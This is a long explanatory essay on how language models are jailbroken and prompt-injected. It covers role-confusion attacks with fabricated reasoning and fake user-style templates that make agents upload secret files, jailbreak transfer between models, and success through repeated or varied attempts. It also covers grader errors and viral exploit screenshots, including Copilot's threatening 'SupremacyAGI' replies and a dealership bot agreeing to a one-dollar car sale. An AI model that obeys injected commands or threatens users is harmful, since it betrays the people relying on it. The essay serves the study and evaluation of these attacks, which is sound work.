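If role confusion makes an attack work, text with a higher score for the imitated role should succeed more often. On gpt-oss-20b, the fabricated passages averaged a reasoning score of 79 percent, compared with 68 percent for the model's genuine reasoning. An imitation can exaggerate the features that the model associates with reasoning. When the fabricated passages were rewritten in ordinary prose, their reasoning score fell to 29 percent and their user score rose to 63 percent.

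The researchers sorted all 626 attempts, 313 in the original style and 313 rewritten, into groups by the reasoning score of the added text. Attempts succeeded 9 percent of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90 percent of the time in the highest. The researchers took the scores from the input alone, before the model had written anything.

The researchers needed a different method for agents because users have no single style to remove. They kept the command to upload the file fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates attributed the command to the user, others to a tool or the assistant, and some gave no role. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2 percent in the group with the lowest user scores to 70 percent in the group with the highest. Templates that named the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent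 by user score.

Perhaps these templates simply work better for some other reason. To check, the researchers fitted a model that predicts success from both the user score *U*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the role that the template names. Its estimate is

ln(odds of success) = −2.16 + 6.01 *U* + 0.84 (if it names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool),

with templates that name the assistant as the baseline. For one of those, a user score of 0.1 gives a 17 percent chance of success and a score of 0.5 gives 70 percent. Among templates that name the same role, each rise of 0.1 in the score multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The score therefore carries information beyond the announced role, even though some of the templates differ only in spacing or capital letters.

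### Cause or symptom?

The rise from 9 to 90 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. Passages in the original style score high and usually succeed, while the rewritten ones score low and usually fail. The difference between these two groups could produce most of the rise, even if the score didn't predict success within either group.

Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests. His main results pointed in the same direction as the original ones, but the score barely predicted success once he held the style fixed. He also found that about 95 percent of the internal difference between the original and rewritten passages lay outside the directions that the probe measures. He compares the probe to a thermometer, which can show who is sick, although cooling it does not make them well.

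To test whether the probe's score reflected a cause of the attacks' success or only a symptom, he changed the hidden states without changing the text. Moving them along the probe's reasoning direction changed the score but hardly changed the success rate, which suggested that the score was only a symptom. He then tried a direction calculated from the difference between successful and refused attacks. This should have changed the success rate, but it barely did. The method was therefore too weak to show anything, and he withdrew his first conclusion.

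Next he replaced the hidden states of the original passages with those of the rewritten ones. The success rate fell from 75 to 25 percent, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. His experiments therefore leave the question of cause open. They also covered only 16 requests to a single model, which is a small sample.

In a reply to Mogford, one of the paper's authors agreed that the probe measures an effect of the model's internal role feature, not the feature itself. The author also said that the team's early success at steering the model hadn't proved robust, and conceded that rewriting a passage changes many things at once, which makes other explanations hard to rule out in that experiment. The paper reports no human check that the rewritten passages kept their full meaning. A reworded passage may also read more like a claim by the user, which would lead the model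 to scrutinize it more, whatever its internal scores.

The author considers the agent experiment cleaner because the command never changed. Any hidden factor that affected both the user score and the success rate would have to respond to real role tags, respond to a false announcement of a role, and influence whether the model obeys. In the author's view, such a factor is the perceived role or part of it.

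This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the template affects obedience only through the perceived role. A template could also make a command easier to notice in a long web page, or make it look like a quotation, and either might change the success rate directly. The agent results show that role confusion is a likely cause of successful injections, but they don't prove that it is one. The evidence that style affects the fabricated-reasoning attack is stronger than the evidence that it does so through the feature the probe measures.

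### Other models and later ones

All the internal measurements in the original paper come from four open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies can run such a probe on GPT-5 or Claude, so the only evidence about closed models is their replies. Ye and colleagues describe gpt-oss-20b in the most detail, but they say it separates all the roles unusually well, which makes it an especially favourable case. Every model they tested clearly distinguished user text from assistant text, but fewer had a clearly separate representation of reasoning.

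Style outweighed tags in certain open models, but ordinary injections still mostly failed in the agent experiment. Willison (2026) went beyond these results in taking the paper to confirm that models can't tell their own privileged text from a user's.

In their plain-language account, last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues say that the leading closed models can now mostly resist fabricated reasoning, but give no figures. The models apparently do this by detecting that a passage doesn't sound like their own reasoning, so they still rely on style. The success rates of over 80 percent are therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work on a leading chatbot today.

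A test on newer open models partly supports the link between role scores and attack success. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares several internal measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. Gupta and Tembey placed 2,000 attacks per model in documents the model had to process, and compared them with 1,000 harmless inputs. Their role probe measures how much the untrusted text resembles system text. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts from the real task, and PIShield is a classifier trained to recognise inputs containing an injection. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacks from harmless inputs.

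| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, consistent with the theory, though the difference was small on Gemma. Attention Tracker separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better than the probe did on both models. Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security company Operant AI, don't present this as a strict replication of the original agent experiment. They measured resemblance to system text, whereas that experiment measured resemblance to user text, and they had strengthened some of the attacks until they worked. They also warn that differences in wording, length or type of attack may explain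 some of the scores.

### Recognising a source and remembering an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist a prompt injection. It can identify the source of the text, for example by treating a command in a web page as data, however it is worded. Or it can recognise the attack from training that included many similar ones, such as attempts to make it upload a file of secrets. Rewording the command may get past a model that relies on recognising familiar attacks, but not one that correctly identifies the source.

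They conclude that today's models rely on memory, citing the probe results and the fact that models with near-perfect scores on fixed tests still fail against human testers who keep adapting their attacks. Their theory also requires a second mechanism like this. On gpt-oss-120b, user-style text kept a user score of 85 percent under tool tags, yet ordinary injections almost never worked on any model except gpt-oss-20b, so something other than correct role tracking must have stopped them.

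PIShield's results in the later test also fit this account. The signs that an input contained an injection were clearest in attacks that failed, perhaps because an obvious attack is easy both to detect and to refuse. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47 percent of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still did not act defensively, so recognising an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it.

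Remembering a text protects a model mainly against people who copy it closely. OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard had a similar weakness, since reworded jailbreaks could sometimes get past it. However, that safeguard may have been a separate program, and not all the prompts it blocked were injections.

Training a model on more attacks can make it too suspicious of harmless text. If it learns to distrust any text that resembles reasoning, it will also distrust its own reasoning and may stop acting on good conclusions. Its written reasoning then becomes a less reliable guide to why it acted, which makes the model harder to supervise. Similarly, an agent that treats every request to upload a file as a possible attack will sometimes refuse its own user's requests.

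### Marking the source more strongly

A role tag usually appears only at the beginning and end of a stretch of text, which may be thousands of tokens long. Several defences try to make the text's source more noticeable throughout. Ye and colleagues divide them into methods that repeat the marking in the text itself and methods that strengthen it inside the model.

Software can mark a token's role inside the model by adding a component to the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. The same word then has one embedding when it comes from the user and another when it comes from a web page. A person typing into a message box can't forge that component. Developers can also train a model to give different sources different authority.

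But adding a marker doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In most ordinary conversations the style already reveals the role, so a model can do well in training while largely ignoring the marker. Training would need many examples in which the style suggests the wrong role and the model can answer correctly only by using the source. Ye and colleagues didn't test any of these defences, but they suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or merely teaches it to recognise more attacks.

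Gupta and Tembey also ask whether a provider could detect an injection by comparing the real tag with the role that a probe predicts. Their role probe had an overall AUROC of only 0.71 on Qwen and 0.77 on Gemma, too low to rely on alone. It would also flag harmless pasted conversations, as would a filter that looks for alternating turns.

### One prompt, several models

People also copy jailbreaks from one chatbot to another. The fabricated-reasoning attack worked on models from four developers, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a weakness the models share. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied more generally whether jailbreaks are more likely to *transfer*, or work on another model, when the two models represent text in similar ways. Their paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, was later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

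They compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Two models' hidden states can't be compared directly, because the lists have different lengths and the same position can mean different things. The researchers therefore compared which prompts each model places close together. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through a model, took the hidden state of the last token about four fifths of the way through the layers, and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. If *G* is the set of all prompt-and-neighbour pairs for one model and *G*′ the set for the other, their similarity is

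*m* = |*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|,

the number of pairs that both models have divided by the number that at least one has. If two models share an average of 60 neighbours out of 100 for each prompt, then *m* = 60/140, or 0.43. Because all the prompts were harmless, the measure shouldn't depend on how the models refuse.

The researchers then ran 33 known types of jailbreak, each with 313 harmful requests, on every model. They collected ten replies to each prompt and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A jailbreak's *strength* on the first model was its average score. It counted as a success on the second model if at least one of its ten replies scored 0.5 or higher.

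The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. This relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The results don't show what percentage of copied jailbreaks succeed.

Similar models might share weaknesses only because their developers used similar safety training. To test this, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and made the models in each pair more alike. They trained one model on the other's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and on examples of its own refusals. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per prompt to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained model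 then worked better on the model it had imitated.

The imitating model had never seen the other model's replies to harmful requests, so shared safety training can't easily explain the improvement. The experiment supports the view that jailbreaks exploit something in how models represent text in general, but it doesn't fully isolate that cause, because training on another model's replies changes more than the measured similarity. Angell and colleagues conclude that providers should also use classifiers outside the model, which they can update independently of it.

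Models derived from the same original are obviously similar. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models adapted from Llama-2-7B-chat. A classifier given only the original model's hidden states predicted which jailbreaks would also work on an adapted model it hadn't been trained on. Its accuracy was around 75 percent or more from about the fifteenth layer onwards. A prompt that works on one company's customised chatbot may therefore have a better chance of working on another built from the same open model. Outsiders can't measure the similarity between rival companies' closed chatbots, so a user can only find out whether a prompt that works on one will work on another by trying it.

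## Repeated trials of the same wording

A person who pastes a prompt once sees only one of the replies the model might have given. To find out how typical that reply is, researchers send the same wording many times and count how often the model switches between refusing and answering.

### How often the decision changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak attached, to four openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five *seeds* at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random draws, so changing it gives a new draw. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. In the revision of 15 October 2026, Larsen reports that the label changed at least once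 for 18 to 28 percent of requests, depending on the model.

| Model | Label changed in 20 runs | Changed in 5 runs at temperature 0 | Changed in 5 runs at temperature 1 | Stability index below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18% | 5% | 13% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 5% | 24% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 9% | 23% | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 28% | 12% | 18% | 12% |

The last column uses Larsen's *Safety Stability Index*, the share of a request's 20 replies that have its most common label. If a model refuses 14 times, answers partly four times and answers fully twice, the index is 14/20, or 0.7. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. A request with 19 refusals and one full answer scores 0.95 and counts as stable, although one user in 20 would have got the answer. A request that the model answers fully all 20 times scores 1, so a high index shows that the model is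 consistent but not that it is safe.

The share of requests whose label changes also depends on how many times the researcher repeats each request. If a model departs from its usual decision in 5 percent of runs, a tester has a 23 percent chance of seeing a departure in five runs and a 64 percent chance in 20. With 100 runs per request, Larsen would probably have found label changes in more than 18 to 28 percent of requests. But many of the changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share across the four models fell from 25 to 11 percent.

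For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how well a single run predicts the most common label over all 20. One run matched for 92.5 percent of requests, three runs for 95 percent, and ten for 98 percent. Larsen recommends at least three. The single-run figure is the same as the average stability index, because if 14 of 20 replies have the same label, a randomly chosen reply has it 70 percent of the time. It is lower than the Claude labels would give because Larsen used a different grader for this part.

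Three runs may show what a model usually does, but they are a poor guide to what a persistent user can get. If a model refuses a request 17 times out of 20, a majority vote over three runs will nearly always be "refuses", but a user who sends the request five times has a 56 percent chance of getting something other than a refusal. Larsen ran each combination of request and model 20 times and found at least one full answer for 454 combinations, 13 percent of the total. For half of these, the expected number of tries needed was two or fewer.

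### Which requests waver

Copyright requests were the least stable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22 percent of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The models fully answered copyright requests 46 percent of the time. Larsen suggests that safety training gives the models clear guidance on self-harm but less clarity on whether reproducing protected text is harmful at all.

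The category figures don't quite fit the rest of the paper. The copyright, hacking and misinformation requests alone would add up to about 130 unstable requests, but the highest total Larsen reports for any model is about 125. Copyright requests can't account for all the changes, because even if every one of them had changed its label at least once, an average of about 14 percent of the other requests must have changed too.

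### Why replies differ at temperature 0

Even at a temperature of 0, where the seed should make no difference, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text in all five runs for only 73 percent of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18 percent.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server usually processes several requests together, and the mix of requests can change that order. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the reply. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives this explanation for its repeated runs, in which only 12 to 58 percent of replies were identical. The verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0 to 4.3 percent of cases. Nearly as many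 verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, so a model's overall score can stay almost the same while the verdicts on particular requests change.

Some of the changes Larsen counted came from the grader instead of the model. The grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at a temperature of 1, so it could give the same text different labels. Haiku did this nine times among the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 wrote five identical replies. Qwen 2.5 had 81 label changes in all at temperature 0, so the grader caused at least a ninth of them.

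### Newer and larger models

Larsen's results cover only small models with no system instructions, and larger ones may be more or less consistent. The closest test on current commercial models is part of a study of persuasion, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). In August 2026, Jordan sent six models 7,664 prompts, most of which were harmless but looked suspicious. He then sent each model the harmless or merely controversial prompts it had refused four more times, at the provider's usual settings. The table gives the share of these prompts that drew both a refusal and a reply that wasn't a refusal within the four new attempts, when two grading models had to agree on each verdict.

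| Model | Prompts with clear verdicts | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 11.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 10.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 462 | 1.9% |

Most first refusals were therefore stable, but Jordan warns against using these figures to rank the models. The graders disagreed mostly about borderline replies, which are also the ones most likely to vary. When a reply counted as a refusal only if both graders called it one, every model's share rose to between 22 and 35 percent. The count also leaves out prompts that a model refused at first and then answered all four times. Jordan sent the clearly harmful prompts only once, so the study doesn't show how often a current model switches between refusing and answering those.

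Half of Opus 5's refusals in the first round came from a separate filter that stopped the prompt before the model could reply. Jordan left these refusals out of the repeated trials. Resending a prompt gets a new reply from the model but may not change the filter's decision, so if a user gets the same refusal every time, it may be coming from the filter rather than the model.

Commercial models also vary at temperature 0. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked various models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups. GPT-5.1 Chat, tested through the API at temperature 0 in November 2025, refused in six of 20 runs and gave a score in the others. Three months later it refused in three of 20, a difference small enough to be chance. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website and in none of 20 through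 the API, so repeated trials in one setting did not predict the result in the other.

### Many tries and many users

Even a very low success rate produces successes if enough people try. If a model complies with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Suppose a copied prompt works 2 percent of the time. A user who tries it 50 times has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. It takes 35 tries to have a better than even chance and 149 to reach 95 percent. If 1,000 users try it once each, about 20 will succeed, and the number will usually fall between 11 and 29. Those 20 did nothing different from the other 980. Each of them now has a real screenshot, and if mainly the successful users post, the prompt will look reliable.

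Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repetition on Llama 2 7B, an openly available model from 2023. When they sent 50 harmful requests once each without a jailbreak, none succeeded. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the program they used. For half of the requests, at least one of the 100 replies passed a grader that checked for specific and convincing content. If every request had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.7 percent per attempt, but some requests probably succeed more often and others hardly ever.

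That difference between requests matters a great deal over thousands of attempts. In an older experiment, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 harmful requests to several models up to 10,000 times each, with small random changes each time. They counted a request as a success if at least one reply contained relevant harmful information, and checked the apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once in plain wording. With the random changes, it complied with 41 percent within 100 attempts and 78 percent within 10,000.

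If all the requests had been equally difficult, a rate of 41 percent after 100 attempts would have grown to more than 99 percent after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues found much slower growth, which they described with the power law

−ln *S* = *a N*^(−*b*),

where *S* is the share of requests that have succeeded after *N* attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. A curve through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28, and gives about 62 percent after 1,000 attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore brought a smaller gain than the one before.

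*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. It also cites earlier mathematical work in which averaging over many different success rates produces roughly this kind of curve. The easy requests succeed early, so later attempts go mostly to the difficult ones. On this view, the curve's shape depends as much on the mix of requests in the test as on the model.

Hughes and colleagues also sent the original wording 500 times, which is closer to what a person does when pasting the same prompt repeatedly. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once. The middle column is calculated from the improvements they report.

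| Model | Same wording, 500 attempts | Varied wording, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 19% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | about 3% | 56% |

Repeating a plain harmful request did little to jailbreak GPT-4o, even over 500 attempts, but varying the wording was very effective. At temperature 0, repeating the same wording barely helped on any model.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20 percent of the time. At that rate, someone who copies such a prompt and tries it three times has about a 51 percent chance of failing every time, even though the prompt worked for the person who found it.

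### What a few successes or failures can establish

Suppose somebody reports that a prompt worked three times out of three. If the true success rate were 37 percent, three successes in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). This makes 37 percent the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the success rate. The result therefore supports the claim that the prompt works more than about a third of the time, which is much weaker than claiming it always works. Even the weaker claim holds only if the person hasn't left out any failures.

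A few failures are just as inconclusive. After five failures in five attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent by the same standard, and after 20 failures in 20 attempts it could be as high as 14 percent. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Five attempts in one afternoon on one account may share a memory, a model version or a filter, in which case they provide less information than five independent attempts.

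### How the grader changes the result

When a model produces many replies to each request, small grading errors add up. A grader that wrongly passes 1 percent of worthless replies has a 63 percent chance of passing at least one out of 100 worthless replies to the same request, and the request then counts as a success.

Nguyen and colleagues gave the replies from their 100-run experiment to three automatic graders. A keyword check, which looks only for common refusal phrases, found a success for all 50 requests. A classifier trained on human preferences found successes for 80 percent of the requests, and a model that followed the StrongREJECT grading rules found them for 50 percent. One of the researchers read the replies informally and arrived at about 42 percent. Some replies that the keyword check counted as successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

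The gap was even wider for a jailbreak that translates requests into languages with little training data. Across three models, it succeeded on 96 percent of requests according to the keyword check but only 2.7 percent under the StrongREJECT rules. Of the 50 replies the researchers examined from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English. But the graders differed in more than strictness. A jailbreak based on nested stories never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded on 37 percent of requests under the StrongREJECT rules.

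Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed those rules because they suspected that many published success rates were exaggerated. A grading model decides whether a reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After converting the two ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

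where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A willing but vague reply with two ratings of 2 scores 0.25, whereas a keyword check would count it as a complete success.

To test the rules, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies for how much each would help someone with a harmful aim. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword check scored replies 0.48 too high on average, and the StrongREJECT rules scored them 0.01 too high. Most of the 37 jailbreaks they then tried scored well below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. A few worked very well, especially those in which another model rewrote the request.

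Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make replies worse. They tested the same jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would answer anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless multiple-choice questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals also tended to lower answer quality. A person who copies such a prompt may therefore get a reply that is less useful than the model can normally give.

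### When researchers can't reproduce a jailbreak

The way replies were graded explains one well-documented failure to reproduce a published result. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach reported a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. Their example was the beginning of a reply that seemed to contain instructions for making a bomb. Souly and colleagues repeated the test and read the complete replies, which were mostly empty or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives. GPT-4 had failed to refuse, as the original study reported, but it hadn't given the help that "success" suggests. The results for translated requests in Nguyen and colleagues' later test are consistent with this finding.

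Another case from 2023 is much less well documented. Researchers had published jailbreaks that a program generated on open models, and reported that the jailbreaks also worked on commercial chatbots. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* summarises an article about them that The Register published on 27 July 2023. According to the comment, a Google researcher acknowledged the team's claim but said that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, couldn't reproduce the examples in the paper. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the paper, replied that "there is some randomness involved".

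Kolter may have been right, but nobody can judge whether chance is a good explanation without knowing how many attempts the Google researcher made, which the comment doesn't include. Google might also have blocked the published examples by then, or changed the model or its instructions. The comment is a second-hand report of one exchange, so it is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

### A sound reproduction test

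Someone might post a prompt that supposedly always gets a chatbot to name its favourite football club, which it normally declines to do. Before seeing any replies, a tester should decide what counts as success, including whether "I'd probably pick Ajax, but I don't really have favourites" qualifies. The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping at the first success would make almost any prompt look effective.

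Every run needs a fresh chat, with memory and custom instructions turned off, because earlier messages can change whether a model answers. Trying again in a chat that already contains a refusal is therefore not a repeat of the same trial. Jordan's study included 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about some kind of institution, and Jordan asked nine models each question ten times under each condition. Starting the conversation with a harmless factual question on the same topic made all nine models less likely to give the opinion, by 18 percentage points on average. Starting with a more extreme version of the question, which the models mostly refused, raised Opus 5's rate of answering from 29 to 66 percent but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 25 to 2 percent.

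The tester should also record the date, the exact model, whether the test used a website, an app or the API, and any settings and instructions the product reveals. Scarso and colleagues saw why the date matters when they tested Grok, xAI's chatbot, on its website. In late October 2025, Grok gave the pseudo-scientific claim credibility scores ranging from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, the scores were all between 70 and 75, although xAI had not announced a new version and the scores through the API hadn't changed.

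To find out whether the wording matters, the tester needs to compare the copied prompt with other versions, such as a neutral paraphrase that keeps its meaning but drops its style, and the plain question. The tester should run each version the same number of times, unlike in the experiment that compared eleven tones with one original wording. Running the versions in random order also helps, because an unannounced update halfway through will then affect all of them about equally. If the copied prompt succeeds 20 times in 100, the paraphrase 19 times and the plain question five times, the exact wording probably adds little, but something in the prompt's content helps. If the paraphrase also succeeds only five times, the style or the exact words probably matter.

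A handful of runs won't reveal such differences. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 8 to 42 percent, and 20 in 100 with a rate from about 13 to 29 percent. A tester needs about 75 runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between 20 and 5 percent. Testing a claim about jailbreaks in general would also require many different requests.

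Whoever grades the replies shouldn't know which version produced them. If a model does the grading, a person should check a sample, including some replies the model counted as failures. Jordan found that simple phrase matching overstated how often GPT-5 mini refused, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It also understated how often Opus 5 refused, because that model's refusals begin more conversationally.

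The tester should publish the result of every run, including refusals, error messages, blocked prompts and replies that were hard to classify. Three successes in three runs put the lower bound on the success rate at 37 percent. If those three successes came from 20 runs, the bound falls to about 4 percent.

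## Public reproductions and the appearance of uniform behaviour

Few people who post a striking chatbot answer also post the runs that turned out differently, so the public mostly sees screenshots that match. A hundred matching screenshots may be copies of one image, or replies to a question that already contained its answer, even though they look like a hundred separate tests.

### One image, posted many times

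In spring 2026, people on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that McDonald's customer-service chatbot would debug computer programs for free. Fast Company found that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, so they amounted to one observation. Grok summarised the story for the news feed on X, writing that "users tested it" and citing 1.6 million views and 30,000 likes. Those numbers measure how far the claim spread, but the people who viewed or liked it may never have tried the bot. A person familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and described the screenshots and videos as probable fakes. Both the unnamed source and the single image of unknown origin are weak evidence.

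A nearly identical story had circulated about the restaurant chain Chipotle in March. Nishant Hooda, who runs the company Docket, posted what looked like Chipotle's bot, Pepper, answering coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated the post as genuine and reported that Chipotle had since fixed the problem. It also lists Docket among the companies that sell testing for such bots, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the subject.

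According to CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), Chipotle spokeswoman Sally Evans called the viral post "Photoshopped" and said that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. She didn't answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use or why the company thought the image was fake. The apparent original poster didn't reply to messages either. Testing Pepper afterwards couldn't settle the matter, because a refusal to write code could mean either that Chipotle had fixed the bot or that it had never been able to write code.

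Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* contradicts the denial. It reported in June that Pepper had written code, that one developer had worked out how the chat window communicated with Chipotle's server, and that another, Rob Dezendorf, had used this to connect Pepper to a programming tool. Chipotle then changed the product to prevent this. Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, quotes the project's own page, which claimed Pepper was "still live". Software that others can run is better evidence than a picture, because they can check it while it works. But Gizmodo describes no test of its own and doesn't mention Chipotle's denial, and Dezendorf says the project started as a joke. Both sides may be partly right, since somebody could have faked an image of a bot that really could write code. The missing evidence is a recorded session in which a reporter gives Pepper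 a newly invented programming task on Chipotle's own site.

24sata's *McPROGRAMER McDonald's uveo AI chatbot za narudžbe, ljudi ga koriste za kodiranje*, a Croatian news report, presented the McDonald's claim as fact and listed Chipotle and the supermarket chain Alcampo as similar cases. *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026), written for the security company NeuralTrust, took the same three cases as confirmation of an industry-wide risk. But the stories are unverified, and the later ones may imitate the first, so they can't confirm one another.

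Reporters reproduced a case of this kind with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. After a post on X in March 2026 showed Rufus answering a robotics question, Tom's Hardware got it to compare two types of computer processor on the first try. That question is close to shopping, since Amazon sells computers, but CIO also replicated the viral examples, which included a coding task and a recipe. Rufus therefore strayed from its purpose for different people with different requests, which suggests a general tendency. None of this was a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse requests like these.

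Even an unedited screenshot can be misleading. WYSU (2026) describes a fake ChatGPT website that the comedian Ben Palmer set up soon after the real one became popular. Some visitors believe they are writing to ChatGPT, but Palmer types the replies himself, so their screenshots would show replies that ChatGPT didn't write. A link to the conversation on the provider's own site would rule out both a forged screenshot and a fake website, although it might not reveal any custom instructions behind the reply.

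### Questions that contain their answers

In December 2023, Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a $76,000 car for one dollar. According to Fast Company, he had first instructed the bot to agree with every statement the user made. Gizmodo's *I'd Buy That for a Dollar* reports that other web users also tricked the bot into saying strange things. Someone who saw only a picture of the final exchange might conclude that the bot would give cars away, but the full conversation suggests that it would follow a customer's instructions. Asking for the one-dollar price without the instruction to agree would have helped show which explanation was right.

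A prompt can also supply the answer less openly, by assuming it. In February 2024, users of Reddit and X shared a text for Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. It complained about the chatbot's new name, SupremacyAGI, and a legal duty to worship it, both of which were made up, and asked to use the old name and be friends. Neowin quotes a reply in which Copilot claimed to be the user's superior and master and threatened severe consequences for disobedience. Other people pasted the same text and got similar messages. According to Windows Central, Copilot also called humans weak and disposable and cited a "Supremacy Act of 2024". At least two versions of the text circulated, with the old name given as Bing in the one Neowin printed and as Copilot in the one in *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona*.

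The name, the legal duty and the worship appeared in everyone's screenshots because they were in everyone's prompt. More screenshots of this kind couldn't reveal whether Copilot had a hidden persona. Let theory *A* be that it had one, and theory *B* that it went along with whatever persona a user named. After any reply, the odds of *A* against *B* change by the rule

new odds = old odds × *P*(reply | *A*) / *P*(reply | *B*).

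If both theories give a 90 percent chance of a SupremacyAGI reply to the shared text, even twenty such replies leave the odds between them unchanged. A neutral question, such as whether Copilot has any other names, is far more useful. If *A* gives a 50 percent chance that the answer is SupremacyAGI and *B* gives 1 percent, one such answer multiplies the odds of *A* over *B* by 50. Ten independent answers without the name divide those odds by about 1,000.

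IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells* includes a rare published failure to reproduce the alarming conversations, based on the reporter's own chats with Copilot. This counts against a hidden persona if the reporter asked ordinary questions, but chance or a recent fix is a more likely explanation if the reporter pasted the shared text.

### Microsoft's account and its critics

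Microsoft told the news site Futurism that the SupremacyAGI replies were "an exploit, not a feature", and that it had taken extra precautions and was investigating, according to The Daily Dot. It gave Bloomberg a fuller explanation, saying that the disturbing behaviour was limited to a few prompts that people had deliberately written to get past its safety systems, and that nobody would encounter it when using Copilot as intended (Davalos and Bass, 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*).

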